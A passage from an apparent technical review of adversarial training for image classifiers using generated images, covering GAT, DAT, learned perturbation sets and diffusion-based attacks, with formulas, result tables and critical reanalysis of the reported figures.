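| Unbiased colours | 88.55% | 85.07% |
| 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

With an unbiased generator, random mixing did better by 3.5 points. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the instability of adversarial training. A search for difficult cases also adds little when random draws already cover every colour. The search becomes valuable when the generator hardly ever draws green or blue, because random mixing then almost never shows those colours to the classifier. In a milder version with more colours and a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, the two methods differed by at most 1.2 points at every level of bias.

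### GAT's training procedure

*Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* introduces Generative Adversarial Training (GAT). Poursaeed and colleagues object that adversarial mixing needs a code for every training photograph, which is too slow for a large collection, and that it changes only the fine styles. They also note that it was outperformed on the unbiased coloured digits. GAT starts from randomly generated images instead of photographs and can change any of the styles, or the noise.

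The attack begins with a random picture g(s, η), where s stands for all the style variables and η for the noise. It looks up the class ℓ to which the classifier F gives the lowest probability, then moves the variables towards that class:

$$s^{t+1}=s^{t}-\alpha_s\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{s}J(F(g(s^t,\eta^t)),\ell)\big)$$

$$\eta^{t+1}=\eta^{t}-\alpha_\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{\eta}J(F(g(s^t,\eta^t)),\ell)\big)$$

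J is the classifier's loss when ℓ is treated as the correct label. Unlike PGD, GAT subtracts the sign of the gradient, because the goal is to lower the loss for a wrong label. The attack can instead raise the loss for the original prediction, but Poursaeed and colleagues found that targeting the least likely class was more effective. For a classifier with two classes, ℓ is the other class. A targeted attack replaces ℓ with a class the attacker chooses.

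The attacker can update the styles, the noise or both, and stops as soon as the classifier's prediction changes. When it updates both, the styles usually dominate because their effects are coarser. During adversarial training, GAT attacks pairs of neighbouring layers separately (1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and so on), so that some images differ in layout and others only in texture. The classifier trains on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, and GAT generates new attacks as the classifier improves.

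To keep out images that might look unreal, GAT also uses an image only if it fools the classifier within 10 steps. Each step moves a style number by 0.004, so it can move by at most 0.04 in total. A noise value can move by at most 2 for LSUN or 1 for faces. Poursaeed and colleagues set no norm limit on the image, but the step limit in effect sets one on the style and noise variables used to generate it. The paper doesn't discuss this effect.

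The rule also affects which pictures the classifier learns from. The paper's *Supplementary Material* reports how many steps the attack needed on 1,000 random images. When any wrong answer counted as success, changing the style took an average of 6.8 steps on LSUN and 7.3 on faces, and changing the noise took 3.7 and 6.2. The LSUN style figure has a standard deviation of 3.6 steps, so a fair number of those attacks probably needed more than 10. Training leaves out those pictures, where the classifier was hardest to fool. As the classifier grows more robust, more pictures should exceed the limit.

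Gowal and colleagues left the coarse styles unchanged because altering them might change the label. Poursaeed and colleagues reply that coarse changes of style do not alter a label such as gender. But in an earlier preprint on the same attack, *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues observed that attacks on a gender classifier sometimes made women's faces more masculine or removed men's beards. If people also see the picture as closer to the other class, it is less clear that the classifier is making a mistake. In a later check, paid workers confirmed 99.2 per cent of the labels, but only for LSUN pictures, not faces.

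The attack also worked against randomised smoothing, a certified defence by Cohen and colleagues that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. The smoothed classifier correctly classified 63.1 per cent of clean images, 37.8 per cent with altered noise and 21.7 per cent with altered style. The 2019 preprint describes this as breaking the defence, but the certificate is still valid, as with the generated digits of Song and colleagues, because it covers only small ℓ2 changes to a given picture.

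### Segmentation and detection

A classifier gives one label to a whole picture, while segmentation gives a category to every pixel, and object detection draws a box around each object and names it. Pictures for these last two tasks need much more detailed labels, which StyleGAN cannot supply.

GAT therefore uses a generator that draws a picture from a map of labels, in which each pixel says what should appear there: sky, grass, a cow. Park, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Image Synthesis with Spatially-Adaptive Normalization*, designed this generator around a layer called SPADE. The layer resembles StyleGAN's style layer, but its scale γ and shift β differ from place to place and come from the label map m:

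$$\gamma_{c,i,j}(m)\,\frac{h_{c,i,j}-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}+\beta_{c,i,j}(m)$$

Here h is the value of feature map c at row i and column j. SPADE never normalises the segmentation map itself, so it preserves the difference between a map that is all grass and one that is all sky. An ordinary network turns each of these maps into a uniform grid of numbers, and subtracting the mean then leaves only zeros in both cases.

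GAT alters γ and β at every layer in steps of 0.001 to raise the loss of a segmentation network called DeepLab-v2. It leaves the label map unchanged, so the map is still the correct answer for the altered picture. For detection, the attack raises the loss of an object detector called RetinaNet in the same way. Training uses the first 10 pictures from each starting point, apparently without checking whether they cause a large error. That check defines the adversarial loop, and the earliest of the ten pictures have changed very little.

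Keeping the map as the label assumes that the generated image matches the map. Park and colleagues tested this on COCO-Stuff, a collection of varied scenes with 182 categories. When the segmenter DeepLab-v2 labelled their generated images, its labels matched the maps on 67.9 per cent of the pixels. Some of the mismatch must be the segmenter's error, but some probably comes from objects that the generator rendered badly, and GAT trains on those pixels too.

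### Accuracy before and after

The table gives GAT's results. The detection figures are average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding every object without false alarms. The other figures are accuracy.

| Task | Clean: before | Clean: after | GAT's attack: before | GAT's attack: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, ten kinds of scene | 88.9% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| CelebA-HQ, gender | 95.7% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
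| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 76.4% |
| Segmentation, COCO-Stuff | 67.9% | 69.1% | 2.7% | 60.2% |
| Detection | 39.0 | 40.2 | 2.0 | 33.7 |

Training on the AC-GAN images of Song and colleagues lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 to 1.4 points, but training on StyleGAN images raises every clean score by 0.4 to 1.2 points. Poursaeed and colleagues attribute the difference to the realism of StyleGAN's images, which they say stay on the data manifold, the thin region of possible images that look real.

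The original classifiers score zero because the attack continues until the classifier is wrong. The paper doesn't make clear whether the attacker searched again after the training, or for how many steps, so it is hard to judge how much the training improved robustness.

A different problem with the segmentation result is that it may not come from photographs. The clean score before training, 67.9 per cent, is exactly what Park and colleagues reported for DeepLab-v2 on their generated COCO-Stuff pictures. This may be a coincidence, or GAT's "clean" test pictures may have been unaltered outputs of the generator, in which case the gain of 1.2 points was measured only on generated scenes. Poursaeed and colleagues do not specify which pictures they used.

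Poursaeed and colleagues also tested a classifier on images from a different source. They trained it to distinguish cars from cats in LSUN, then tested it on LSUN and on ImageNet, whose many cat breeds and car types they merged into two classes. GAT raised accuracy from 94.2 to 94.7 per cent on LSUN and from 91.4 to 92.0 per cent on ImageNet. The gap between the two datasets barely shrank, from 2.8 to 2.7 points, so the classifier became slightly more accurate overall but hardly better at handling the change of source.

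The baseline of 94.2 per cent is strangely low for such an easy task, given that models could already tell birds from bicycles perfectly in 2018. Mislabelled photographs or a poorly trained classifier might explain it, and either would leave room for improvements that have little to do with adversarial examples. The preprint abstract of *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* includes a claim of better performance on images from other sources, but the abstract published at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2021 omits it.

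### Other attacks

Poursaeed and colleagues make a more ambitious claim, that GAT protects against attacks not used in training. They tested the LSUN classifier against four: PGD; a spatial attack, which shifts pixels to distort the picture slightly; a recolouring attack; and a perceptual attack, which limits changes with a learned measure of visual similarity. They compared GAT with models trained on PGD, spatial and recoloured images, and with two other methods. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains on perceptual attacks, and AdvProp trains on norm-bounded images but processes them through separate normalisation layers. The last column of the table is a recalculation.

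| Trained with | Clean | PGD | Spatial | Recolour | Perceptual | GAT's attack | Mean as printed | Mean of the four external attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 89.5% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% | 78.4% | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| PAT | 72.4% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 36.5% | 39.8% |
| AdvProp | 89.4% | 57.6% | 6.0% | 38.5% | 3.5% | 7.8% | 22.7% | 26.4% |
| PGD | 81.2% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% | 6.3% | 13.0% | 25.6% |
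| Spatial | 76.3% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 4.1% | 2.2% | 5.4% | 3.7% | 18.9% |
| Recolour | 88.6% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 1.7% | 4.7% | 3.5% | 17.5% |

Each model's printed mean leaves out the attack it trained on, so the rows average different sets of attacks. The other methods' means include GAT's own attack, which lowers most of them, but GAT's mean does not. The rule is also applied inconsistently, since AdvProp trains on norm-bounded images but its mean of 22.7 per cent includes PGD. Without PGD, its mean is about 14.0, almost the same as that of plain PGD training. PAT's printed mean of 36.5 per cent appears to be a mistake, because the four figures behind it average 36.8.

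GAT averages 42.1 per cent over the same four external attacks, and PAT averages 39.8. This comparison slightly favours PAT, because it trained on one of the four. Over the three attacks that neither method used in training, GAT leads by 46.5 to 43.0. Almost all of that lead comes from recolouring, where GAT is 9.8 points ahead. It is 0.7 points behind on PGD and 1.5 ahead on the spatial attack. Recolouring is also the external attack most like GAT's own training images, many of which had altered colours because StyleGAN's fine styles mainly control colour.

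GAT's advantage over PAT is much clearer on clean images, at 89.5 against 72.4 per cent. If these numbers are right, GAT matches the broadest of its rivals on robustness and avoids a loss of 16.5 points compared with the ordinary model. Narrowly trained models do far worse against attacks they were not trained on. For example, the model trained on spatial changes scores 66.0 per cent against that attack and at most 4.1 per cent against the other three external ones. Poursaeed and colleagues do not state the size limits or the number of steps for these attacks, and a stronger PGD attack could change the rankings.

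### How firm the clean gains are

AdvProp's clean accuracy on LSUN is 89.4 per cent, within 0.1 points of GAT's, and both are above the ordinary model's 88.9. AdvProp trains on norm-bounded images, which are supposed to lower clean accuracy, so a gain of about half a point on this task does not require realistic generated images and may not require anything specific to GAT.

Half a point is also close to what chance could produce. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the rise from 96.1 to 96.5 per cent means 350 errors instead of 390. If the two models' errors were unrelated, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 13 per cent of the time. Their errors probably overlap, which makes chance a less likely explanation than that figure suggests. But training the same network twice from different random starts also gives different accuracies, and repeated runs are needed to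 measure how much they vary. Poursaeed and colleagues report no repeated runs, and no error bars on any accuracy.

The figures also differ slightly between the two versions of the work. The text of the 2019 preprint gives the ordinary LSUN classifier's accuracy as 87.7 per cent, but its table gives 88.9, as does the later paper. This 1.2-point difference is twice the claimed gain. Segmentation accuracy after training is 69.3 per cent in the preprint and 69.1 in the later paper.

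However, the clean score rose on all five tasks. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all five would rise only one time in 32. Poursaeed and colleagues also tried a weak form of norm-bounded training, with a limit of 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. Clean accuracy on LSUN fell to 88.4 per cent with up to two attack steps and 87.8 with up to five. On faces, it fell from 95.7 per cent to 95.1 and 94.6 respectively. Accuracy fell further with more steps on both datasets, which suggests that differences of this size are not all noise. The results also show that weak attacks don't always help. I think the improvement in clean accuracy is probably real, at least for the classifiers.

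It is unclear whether GAT's gain comes from training on images made to fool the model. GAT also gives the model a large supply of StyleGAN pictures that the ordinary model never saw, and these could help even if they weren't made to fool it. The paper doesn't compare GAT with training on the same number of generated pictures before the attack alters them, though this would have required no extra generation because every attack starts with such a picture. The closest comparison comes from adversarial mixing, where the adversarial search beat random selection on four face attributes but did worse on evenly coloured digits. Those experiments used 64 by 64 faces and changed only fine styles, so they make it plausible that GAT's selection helps but don't establish it. No independent replication of GAT's figures seems to have appeared by 2026.

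## Altering real photographs through learned codes

Adversarial mixing needs a slow search to find a code for each photograph. An encoder, a network trained to turn images into codes, finds one in a single pass. The attacker can then alter the code of any labelled photograph and decode the result. Mao and colleagues use an encoder in discrete adversarial training (DAT), which they built on an image model called VQGAN.

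### From pixels to a codebook

VQGAN's encoder shrinks a photograph to a grid of short vectors. VQGAN then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed list of vectors that it learned in training:

$$q(v_{ij})=\arg\min_{z_k\in\mathcal{Z}}\|v_{ij}-z_k\|$$

Here v is the encoder's vector at row i and column j, and 𝒵 is the codebook. A decoder rebuilds the picture from the chosen entries. In the main version, each grid cell covers 8 by 8 pixels and the codebook has 16,384 entries, so a 224 by 224 pixel photograph becomes 784 entries, like a text of 784 words. VQGAN's training rewards reconstructions that resemble the original, and feedback from a discriminator trains the decoder to produce realistic detail.

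Write Q for the whole process of encoding, looking up and decoding. DAT's objective is then

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_\delta L\big(\theta,\,Q(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

This is the formula for norm-bounded training with Q added and the limit on δ removed. The attacker changes the pixels before VQGAN encodes them. The change affects the decoded image only if it moves some cell's vector closer to a different codebook entry, because otherwise the lookup returns the same entries as before.

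The lookup makes it hard to find a good δ. A tiny change in a vector usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so the gradient through this step is zero almost everywhere. The usual remedy is a straight-through estimator, which ignores the lookup and copies the gradient from the chosen entry to the encoder's vector. The gradient must still pass through the decoder and encoder, and Mao and colleagues put the cost at more than three times the memory and computation of ordinary adversarial training. They therefore copy the gradient across the whole of VQGAN, on the grounds that a reconstruction looks almost the same as its photograph. Each training step runs as follows:

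1. Pass the photograph x through VQGAN to get the reconstruction Q(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss at Q(x) and multiply it by α, normally 0.1, to get δ.
3. Add δ to the original photograph and pass the sum through VQGAN.
4. Train the classifier on the decoded picture with the photograph's label.

At the normal setting, the attack changes 3.8 per cent of the codebook entries, or about 30 of the 784. After training, the classifier works on ordinary photographs without VQGAN.

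### DAT's results on ImageNet

Mao and colleagues added DAT to several classifiers without changing their other training settings. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and the vision transformers (ViTs) process a picture as a sequence of patches. ImageNet-C contains photographs damaged by noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults, and its score measures error, so lower is better. ImageNet-R contains cartoons, graphics and other renditions. Each cell gives the score without DAT, then with it.

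| Model | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.13 → 76.52 | 76.70 → 74.16 | 36.17 → 41.90 |
| ResNet-50 with two other augmentations | 75.82 → 77.10 | 53.55 → 50.82 | 46.77 → 47.88 |
| ViT-B | 79.91 → 81.46 | 54.50 → 44.65 | 39.46 → 47.34 |
| ViT-Huge, pre-trained | 86.90 → 87.02 | 33.92 → 31.40 | 64.12 → 65.61 |

Every score in the table improved, and ViT-B gained the most. The gains in clean accuracy in the top and bottom rows are small, at 0.39 and 0.12 points, or 195 and 60 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. But the ResNet-50 became less accurate on photographs with fog or altered contrast.

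DAT takes 3.5 times as long as ordinary training, while adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes 11 times as long. The computation VQGAN needs grows with the square of the image's width, so for object detection Mao and colleagues tried only lightweight detectors with inputs under 512 pixels. DAT raised their average precision by 0.1 to 0.9 points.

Adversarial training can also raise clean accuracy on ImageNet without a codebook. In the same comparison, ResNet-50 reached 77.59 per cent with AdvProp, and ViT-B reached 81.68 per cent with Pyramid AT, which adds pixel changes at several scales. Both methods beat DAT on clean images, but DAT did better on most of the harder test sets.

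### How much the attack contributes

Mao and colleagues ran the control that GAT lacks. For ResNet-50 they compared DAT with training on unaltered reconstructions, and with training on reconstructions in which random entries replaced 3.8 per cent of the codes. The last column gives accuracy under FGSM, a one-step pixel attack.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R accuracy | FGSM accuracy |
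|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.13% | 76.70 | 36.17% | 12.19% |
| Unaltered reconstructions | 76.38% | 76.31 | 38.41% | 23.94% |
| 3.8% of codes changed at random | 76.47% | 74.71 | 40.19% | 29.01% |
| 3.8% changed by the attack | 76.52% | 74.16 | 41.90% | 30.66% |
| 7% changed by the attack | 75.93% | 75.09 | 40.27% | 34.47% |
| 13% changed by the attack | 74.28% | 77.25 | 38.75% | 36.20% |

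Random changes account for 0.34 of the 0.39-point gain in clean accuracy, and for 70 to 91 per cent of the gain in the other three columns. The attack improves every measure further, but on clean images it adds only 0.05 points, or 25 more photographs classified correctly. For this network, DAT's better clean accuracy therefore comes almost entirely from plain augmentation. Mao and colleagues do not tabulate this comparison for ViT-B, where the gains were larger.

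An earlier experiment suggests that codes can help transformers a good deal even without adversarial search. *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (2021) describes a ViT that receives VQGAN codes as an extra input. Its clean accuracy rose from 78.73 to 79.48 per cent and its ImageNet-C error fell from 53.51 to 46.22. That model also has the codes at test time, so its results are only loosely comparable with DAT's.

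The familiar trade-off reappears in the last two rows of the table. As the attack changes more codes, accuracy under FGSM keeps rising, but clean accuracy falls below that of ordinary training.

When Mao and colleagues capped δ at 4/255 before the second pass through VQGAN, clean accuracy was 76.47 per cent and ImageNet-C error 74.12, practically the same as without a cap. The capped examples are still not norm-bounded, because VQGAN redraws the picture and the result can differ from the photograph by more than 4/255. Even a small δ is enough to exploit this redrawing.

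Mao and colleagues argue that realistic pictures do no harm. To support this, they recorded statistics from one of ResNet-50's normalisation layers and found that DAT's pictures matched clean photographs more closely than pixel attacks did. Mixed statistics in these layers can't directly explain the result for ViT-B, which has no such layers. Mao and colleagues' tests of other image models are better evidence. ResNet-50's clean accuracy was 75.65 per cent with a VQGAN whose cells cover 16 by 16 pixels, and 75.23 per cent with the blurrier image model from DALL-E, OpenAI's text-to-image system, compared with 76.13 per cent after ordinary training. Cutting the main VQGAN's codebook from 16,384 entries to 256 left clean accuracy unchanged, so the detail that survives reconstruction seems to matter more than the size of the codebook.

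### Learning one kind of change from pairs

DAT doesn't let its user choose what kind of change the attack makes. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from a particular change, such as new lighting, and train a generator to imitate it. The training requires pairs of images, x and x̃, that show the same thing before and after the change.

Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which has three networks. The encoder sees both images and proposes a distribution q of codes that describe the change. The prior network sees only x and predicts a distribution p of likely codes. The decoder g takes a code z and the original image and draws the altered one. Training maximises the right-hand side of

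$$\log p(\tilde x\mid x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid \tilde x,x)}\big[\log p(\tilde x\mid z,x)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tilde x,x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)$$

The first term rewards the decoder for reproducing the altered image. The second penalises codes that the prior network would not have expected, which keeps the codes for real changes close together. The learned perturbation set is everything the decoder can draw from codes within a distance ε of the prior's centre:

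$$\mathcal{S}(x)=\{\,g(\mu(x)+u\cdot\sigma(x),\,x)\;:\;\|u\|_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and spread that the prior network predicts for x. Wong and Kolter choose ε so that the ball contains the encoder's average code for every pair in a separate validation set. Adversarial training runs PGD on u instead of the pixels and trains the classifier on the worst image it finds, with the original label.

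Wong and Kolter prove that a well-trained CVAE's set contains a close approximation of the real altered image. There is no guarantee that every image in the set is a realistic alteration. In one of their examples, the average error shrinks to zero while the maximum error grows without limit. An adversarial search looks for extreme cases, so it may well find the codes that the decoder handles badly. With the lighting generator, attacks at the full radius began to produce dark shadows that obscured the objects.

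### Corrupted photographs and changed lighting

For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter trained the CVAE on 12 kinds of corruption (blurs, weather effects and digital faults) at their highest severity. They then trained classifiers in four ways. The attacks in the last two columns search the learned set within a radius of 3.9, which covers half of the real corruptions' codes, or 10.2, which covers three quarters.

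| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| The corrupted images themselves | 90.6% | 87.7% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random images from the CVAE | 94.5% | 90.5% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial images from the CVAE | 94.6% | 90.3% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

Adversarial training costs 0.6 points of clean accuracy and adds 23.3 points on corrupted photographs. Random images from the same generator do equally well on both. The search pays off only under attack, by 2.8 points at the smaller radius and 12.2 at the larger. (The paper's text makes the robustness gain over training on corrupted images look bigger than it is, by setting 66 per cent at radius 3.9 against 17.8, which belongs to radius 10.2. The matching figure is 37.2.)

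Both CVAE methods also beat training on the images the CVAE learned from. One likely reason is that the generator can add variety by blending the 12 fixed versions of each photograph in the original data and varying their strength.

The lighting experiment had the opposite result. It trained a network to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic, using about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. No version of a scene counts as the unaltered one, so ordinary accuracy is measured across the real lighting conditions. Training on a single lighting angle gave 37.2 per cent, and training on the real photographs under all the lightings gave 45.2. Adversarial training with the CVAE gave 41.7, and training on random CVAE images gave 41.5. Since these last two are so close, the 3.5-point gap between adversarial training and training on all the real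 photographs probably comes from using generated lighting rather than from searching for difficult cases.

Under attack at the full radius, adversarial training scored 35.4 per cent, compared with 27.1 per cent for training on the real photographs. Some of those attacks produce obscuring shadows that a person might struggle with too. At a radius of 7.35, which covers half of the real lighting codes, adversarial training led by 1.4 points. Both comparisons use a test set of only 30 scenes.

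*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) combines learned sets of this kind with formal verification, which aims to prove that no code within the radius changes a network's output. Like the certificates for pixel changes, such a proof covers only a defined set of images, in this case those the generator can produce.

### Data, limits and reconstruction errors

DAT is easier to apply because it needs only labelled photographs and a ready-made VQGAN. The main version worked on ImageNet even though its codebook was learned from a different collection, OpenImages. A learned perturbation set requires pairs of original and altered images, though perhaps not many for each original. When Wong and Kolter rotated, resized and moved MNIST digits, one altered copy of each digit gave about the same approximation error as an unlimited number of copies.

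The CVAE method has an explicit limit, the radius ε, which the user can reduce if the images look wrong. DAT has no such limit on the final picture. Its step size α controls how many codes change, but one new code can alter an eye or a patch of fur.

Reconstruction errors also enter the two training sets differently. DAT decodes the whole picture from its codes, so VQGAN's errors appear even in places the attack didn't change. Mao and colleagues found that coarser grids lost some of the spots on a peacock's tail, which is serious when a label depends on such markings. The CVAE's decoder receives the original image as well as the code, so it has to learn only the change. Wong and Kolter credit this for the lack of blur. The CVAE's errors are more likely to be false lighting or weather. Some errors also make the original label doubtful. Mao and colleagues show an otter that came out looking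 more like a dog. They believe such cases are rare but give no count.

### Vision-language models and newer tokenisers

One successor, *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), uses a second model to check the altered pictures. This teacher is CLIP, which was trained on a huge collection of captioned images. The method alters each photograph to raise CLIP's loss, passes it through VQGAN, and keeps it only if CLIP still classifies it correctly. A smaller student model then learns to match CLIP's output on these pictures instead of the original labels, which may no longer be right. The method does not check whether the pictures fool the student. Because CLIP doesn't change, the same pictures can be used throughout training, which reduces the computation to twice that of ordinary training.

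ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-R reached 65.1 per cent, against 47.3 with DAT. Learning from CLIP on ordinary photographs gave 51.5 per cent, and training on the altered pictures without CLIP's guidance gave 51.7, so the high score depends on combining the two. Accuracy on clean images was 79.6 per cent, slightly below the 79.9 of the same model without the method and well below DAT's 81.5. ResNet-50's clean accuracy also fell slightly, from 76.1 to 75.7 per cent. The large gain on ImageNet-R is due in large part to CLIP's far broader training data, which DAT did not have.

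Image tokenisers, models like VQGAN that turn pictures into codebook entries, have improved since 2022. *VQ-Transplant* (2026) reports that recent VQGAN-based designs give the best reconstructions so far, which should suit DAT. However, tokenisers differ in how much changing a code affects the picture. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (2026) found that noise could alter the codes of LlamaGen's tokeniser without noticeably affecting the picture, while MaskGIT's tolerated only a few changes.

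Some new tokenisers are also easy to attack. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, tested a classifier built on the UniTok tokeniser. Pixel changes of at most 2/255 cut its ImageNet accuracy from 67.3 per cent to zero. Attacks on another tokeniser, TiTok, badly distorted the decoded pictures. DAT's single step is much weaker than those attacks, but using DAT with such a tokeniser would increase the risk of training on pictures that no longer match their labels.

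Bhagwatkar and colleagues respond by retraining the tokeniser's encoder so that an altered photograph gets nearly the same vectors as the clean one. With a training limit of 4/255, UniTok's clean accuracy on ImageNet fell only to 66.9 per cent, and its accuracy under the 2/255 attack rose to 31.9 per cent. Raising the limit to 16/255 cut clean accuracy to 42.3 per cent and gave almost no further gain against that attack. This method trains the tokeniser on norm-bounded changes, whereas DAT uses a fixed tokeniser to make unrestricted examples for training a classifier. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) alters photographs in a way closer to DAT's, by changing their code in the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion, but it uses the altered photographs to attack classifiers. No known work from 2025 or 2026 trains a classifier in DAT's way with one of the newer tokenisers.

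## Diffusion models as a source of training images

Diffusion models, the technology behind text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, have replaced GANs as the usual way to generate unrestricted adversarial images. *VENOM* (2025), an attack that starts from a text prompt, attributes this to their stability and image quality. Realism matters for training too, since Poursaeed and colleagues blamed unrealistic AC-GAN images for a loss of accuracy on clean images. But attack papers measure how often the generated images fool a classifier, which doesn't show whether training on them would improve a classifier.

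### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training it sees photographs with varying amounts of random noise and learns to predict the noise in each. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, in anything from five steps to a thousand. One step is

$$\bar x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\Big(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\tilde\epsilon_t\Big)+\sigma_t z_t$$

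Here x_t is the unfinished picture with t steps to go, and ε̃_t is the model's prediction of the noise in that picture. The fixed numbers α_t describe how quickly noise built up in training, and ᾱ_t is the product of the first t of them. The last term adds a little fresh noise z_t of strength σ_t, so the same starting point can lead to different pictures.

The label or text prompt affects the picture through ε̃_t. The model predicts the noise once with the label y and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

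$$\tilde\epsilon_t=(1+s)\,\epsilon(x_t,y)-s\,\epsilon(x_t)$$

A larger s makes the picture follow the label more closely. Stable Diffusion applies the same procedure to a compressed code and decodes the result into pixels. An attacker can interfere with the denoising steps or change only the prompt.

### Adding the classifier's gradient

Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, interfere with the steps. Their goal is a picture of class y that a classifier f assigns to a chosen wrong class, y_tar. After each ordinary denoising step towards y, they add a small push:

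$$\tilde x_{t-1}=\bar x_{t-1}+\sigma_t^2\,s_a\,\nabla\log p_f(y_{\text{tar}}\mid\bar x_{t-1})$$

The gradient gives the direction in which f's confidence in the wrong class grows fastest, and s_a scales the step. The formula comes from Bayes' theorem. Ideally, the attacker would draw the next picture with probability proportional to the diffusion model's probability of producing it times f's probability of labelling it y_tar. The diffusion factor is a bell curve with variance σ_t². If the logarithm of the classifier factor is nearly linear over short distances, multiplying the two leaves the curve's width unchanged and moves its centre by σ_t² times the gradient.

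Once the picture is finished, ScoreAdv uses f's gradient to adjust the starting noise and repeats the process, for three rounds in all. It can also imitate a photograph by blending a noisy copy of it into the picture at each step, in the regions that a saliency map marks as the ones f relies on to recognise the correct class. This mostly preserves the object while leaving the rest of the picture freer to change.

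The push depends on how f responds to a noisy, half-finished picture, but f was trained on clean ones. Huang and Tang's version for face recognition corrects for this by first estimating the clean picture, but their formula for classifiers does not.

*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses PGD instead of a single push to search for a harmful change after each denoising step. The change must stay within an ℓ2 limit that is always below the diffusion model's own noise level, and the remaining denoising steps tend to remove conspicuous traces of the attack.

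Both methods often fool classifiers. ScoreAdv succeeded in 97.6 per cent of its attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, and the images made against that network fooled nine others 51.2 per cent of the time on average. But an attack counts as a success whenever f outputs the wrong class, and Huang and Tang assume that the picture still shows the class they requested. They also found that a stronger push fools f more often but lowers image quality.

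Chen and colleagues used AdvDiffuser to attack the same adversarially trained face classifier that Song and colleagues had attacked with an AC-GAN. They report a success rate of 99.1 per cent, compared with 91.1 per cent for the AC-GAN. People had checked the labels of the AC-GAN faces, so the two rates are comparable only if people also checked the labels of the AdvDiffuser faces.

### Searching over the prompt

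A text-to-image model turns each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, its embedding, which an attacker can adjust by gradient descent like any other code. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SD-NAE*, adjust only the embedding of the word that names the class. For the prompt "A high-quality image of a cat", they keep the starting noise z and all the other words fixed, and solve

$$\min_{\hat e_k}\;L\big(f(G(z;\,E(e_0,\dots,\hat e_k,\dots,e_{K-1}))),\,y\big)+\lambda R(\hat e_k,e_k)$$

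Here e_k is the original embedding of "cat" and ê_k the altered one. E is the network that combines the word embeddings, and G is Stable Diffusion. With y set to a wrong class, the loss L falls as f becomes more confident in that class. The term R penalises distance from the original embedding, so that the picture still shows a cat. In practice, Lin and colleagues set λ to zero and limited the distance by taking only 20 small steps.

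Lin and colleagues tested the method on ten ImageNet classes, with 20 starting pictures for each, all of which a ResNet-50 classified correctly. A search succeeded if it produced at least one picture that fooled the network and that they themselves recognised as the intended class. Of the 200 searches, 43.5 per cent succeeded. Changing the starting noise instead succeeded in 10 per cent of searches, and changing the combined embedding of the whole prompt succeeded in 20 per cent. The attack of Song and colleagues succeeded in 14 per cent when applied to BigGAN, a much stronger GAN than the one they had used.

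The 43.5 per cent is lower than ScoreAdv's 97.6, but it includes a human check of the label. It also comes from unusually easy classes. Lin and colleagues started with 100 classes, kept the 25 on which the ResNet-50 correctly labelled at least 90 per cent of Stable Diffusion's ordinary pictures, and chose the ten that were easiest for people to judge.

Later attacks build on the same idea. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) also searches over the embeddings of the words that name the class. The attack in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) can change either the prompt's embedding or the image's latent code.

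### Training on images from adversarial prompts

Huang and Tang do not train a classifier on their images, and Lin and colleagues offer theirs mainly as test data. Chen and colleagues, however, report that adversarial training with AdvDiffuser makes models more robust to kinds of attack they did not train on. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (Yeo, Atanov and colleagues, 2024) provides more detailed evidence, with controls for plain augmentation.

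Their search looks for a prompt that makes many pictures difficult at once. The prompt c_w consists of invented words whose embeddings w have no fixed meaning, and the search solves

$$\max_w\;\mathbb{E}_{y}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim g(y,c_w)}\;L\big(f(\tilde x),y\big)$$

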